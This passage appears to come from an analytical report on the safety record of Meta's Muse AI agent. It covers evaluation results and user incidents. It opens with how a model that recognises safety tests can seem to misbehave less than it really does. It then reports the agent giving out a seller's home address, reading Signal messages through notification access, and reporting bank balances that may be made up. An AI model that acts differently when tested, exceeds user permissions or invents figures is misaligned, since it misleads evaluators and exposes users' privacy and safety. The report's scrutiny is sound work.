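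If the real rate is 5% and the model recognises 60% of the tests, testers will measure 2%. If its successor has the same real rate but recognises 80%, they will measure 1%. The successor would seem to misbehave half as often without having improved. Muse Spark's case was less extreme, judging by Meta's follow-up. But a claim that one model is more aligned than another should include the recognition rates for both, and Meta's promised report would be the natural place to publish them.

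Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland helped develop. The university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* explains that PropensityBench measures what a model tends to do, while most safety tests measure what it can do. The test gives the model simulated access to risky tools and records how often the model chooses them. For example, the model might be able to override an industrial safety warning or hack a competitor's network.

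This is close to what matters for a personal agent, because someone who gives the Muse agent access to their email knows that it can send an embarrassing message and wants to know how likely it is to do so. But a model might recognise that a simulated button for overriding a safety warning is a test.

### Early trials and complaints about the agent

Use of the agent provides evidence that laboratory tests can't, because users connect it to their real accounts and ask for things that Meta's engineers didn't think of. Meta says the agent ran on Muse Spark before October 12, so complaints from that period aren't evidence about Watermelon. Many of them concern permissions and other parts of the surrounding software, and a better model wouldn't necessarily fix those problems.

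Gizmodo's early trial of Muse was fairly harmless. According to the headline, the agent let the writer waste a "mind-boggling amount of free compute on nothing in particular", which suggests that the free allowance at launch was generous. But a trial without a particular goal can't show whether the agent is good at errands.

Matt Robb used the agent to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing, Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* for Android Authority. The agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb did not realise that someone was coming to his home. The evidence is his own account and the screenshots he posted on Threads. Meta was investigating the incident.

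It was unclear whether the agent had exceeded its permissions or used ones that Robb had already given it. If it exceeded them, the software that enforces permissions is broken. If Robb had approved something like "handle this sale", every step was arguably part of the job, and the flaw is that one general approval can cover the release of a home address. The second problem may be harder to fix, because an agent that asks about every step saves its user very little work. Meta could require separate approval for a few sensitive steps, such as sharing an address or agreeing to meet someone.

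Another problem was that human contractors made some of the agent's phone calls, and one contractor reportedly "got racist". Wang had announced on September 16 that Meta was expanding a test in which the agent could call businesses for its users. Six days later, Reuters reported that Meta had tested a "human concierge", according to Pearl (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*.

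The arrangement creates an obvious privacy problem. Someone might ask software to call a clinic about an embarrassing medical problem but would not want a contractor to hear about it. It also makes the agent harder to judge, since a person may have handled a successful call.

### Access to private messages

Complaints that the agent read personal messages without permission led to the most thorough outside investigation of it so far. Wang responded that users who made such complaints may have forgotten granting access. Reuters did something like a test of this explanation in November.

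*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by the agent. One employee wrote that the agent had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she had not given it access to other apps and did not remember being asked. A colleague replied that the agent had access to notifications by default on Android phones, which he had discovered when it contacted him about apps he hadn't connected.

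Reuters described the incident to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked the agent to read Signal messages on different devices. It succeeded on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, both times without using Meta's connectors.

- On Android, the agent used its permission to see notifications, which contained the text of the messages.
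- On the laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides so that people with disabilities can operate a computer.

The agent did not break Signal's encryption. End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit between devices, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and any software with permission to read the notification can then read the message. Changing the model would not prevent this access, though a better model might recognise that a user who never connected Signal probably doesn't want reminders about it.

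Wang's explanation could be technically correct, since the agent used permissions from its initial setup and the employee may well have tapped a button that allowed access to notifications. But "allow notifications" sounds like permission to send them, and few people would guess that it lets an agent read their sister's private messages. The default setting that the colleague found also makes forgetting a less convincing explanation, because the employee may not have had to make a choice at all.

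The experiment is good evidence that the agent could still read the messages in November. It is weaker evidence about how often the agent does so without being asked, because the testers asked it to read them, whereas the employee said the agent had acted on its own.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said the agent could reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That seems to conflict with the colleague's account of a default permission. Other outlets have since repeated Reuters' findings, including Fortune, where *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) recounted the Signal incident. These articles rely on the Reuters investigation, so they don't add independent evidence.

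A columnist for Inc. Magazine accused the agent of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. Apple then changed its operating system, in the week of Paul's report, to give people more control over how agents use their data.

### Bank balances that belonged to someone else, or to nobody

Other employees feared that the agent was mixing up accounts. They reported messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. In November, an employee who used the agent to check fishing weather and tides received his usual update with a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57 added. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with the agent and was afraid it was sending him another person's information.

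Roberts said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. The fact that they were given to the cent does not prove they were, because a model can invent precise numbers as easily as round ones.

Meta is in a much better position to find out, because it could check whether any user had connected accounts with those two balances, and whether the numbers had entered the employee's virtual machine from outside or first appeared in the model's output. If they came from another customer, the separation between users' virtual machines, one of Meta's main privacy promises, had failed. If the model invented them, no one's data leaked, but the agent is still unsafe to rely on for money, because someone who did have a Capital One account might believe a made-up balance and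 spend accordingly.

It is uncertain which model was responsible. On November 6, Meta introduced specialised models trained with Muse Wonder. The employee wrote his message in November, before Paul's report on the 18th, so it could have come before or after that change. Even if it came after, the fault would lie with one of the new models or the software around it, not with Muse Wonder itself.

### The Montana investigation and people who never signed up

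On November 23, Austin Knudsen, the attorney general of Montana, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation into the agent. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that a state can make before deciding whether to sue. Meta has 30 days to respond, so the deadline falls shortly before Christmas. Knudsen did not name the other states.

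The investigation is examining whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the agent secure. Knudsen wants documents on how Meta uses people's data, how minors use the agent and how well Meta checks users' ages. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* also mentions worries that the agent reads emails and texts without permission.

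The investigation lets Knudsen demand records that journalists can't, and those records might settle whether the bank balances belonged to real people. It is not a finding that Meta did anything wrong, and because it began after the press reports, it doesn't confirm them.

Knudsen also asked about any profile or page that the agent creates "for every person in the user's life". Such profiles affect people who have never used the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026) had raised the same concern in October in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, about an agent that remembers its users' friends, relatives and contacts. For example, if a woman mentions her father's wheelchair so that the agent will find a suitable hotel, she has told it something about his health. She can ask it to forget this, but he may not know that it has the information.

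This is hard to avoid in a useful assistant. A human secretary would also remember the wheelchair, and few people would object. The concern is greater with Meta because it could hold such details about the same man from many users, along with any data from his own Facebook account. Meta says it keeps each user's agent separate, which would prevent the agents from combining their information about him. The documents Knudsen has demanded should show whether it does.

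### How many people use the agent

The agent has spread quickly, helped by heavy promotion on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The published figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 5 million in the first 22 days | Downloads, as estimated by the analytics firm Sensor Tower |
| More than 10 million by November 18 | Downloads, according to Paul |
| 10 million by November | Setups, meaning people who created an agent |
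| About a quarter | Share of people with an account who return each day, according to Meta |

Downloads and setups are different counts, because some people download an app and never open it, while others use the agent on the web. The two 10 million figures may therefore be separate counts that happen to be close, or one count described loosely. If 10 million people have set up the agent and a quarter return each day, it has about 2.5 million daily users. That is a lot for a two-month-old product, but less than 0.1% of the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps.

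These numbers show that people are interested in the agent and that many find it worth returning to. They don't measure its safety, because most users would never notice if the agent read a message in the background or a stray detail reached a contractor. Meta's terms of service also hold users responsible for what the agent does, so a user may face the consequences of a mistake they didn't see.

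What "isolated incidents" means also depends on the number of users. Suppose each daily user gives the agent two tasks a day and one task in 100,000 ends in a serious privacy failure. An individual user would experience one less than once a century, on average, but 2.5 million daily users would experience about 50 every day. Two dozen complaints from employees can't show whether the real rate is higher or lower than one in 100,000, because nobody outside Meta knows how many tasks those employees gave the agent or how many failures they didn't notice.
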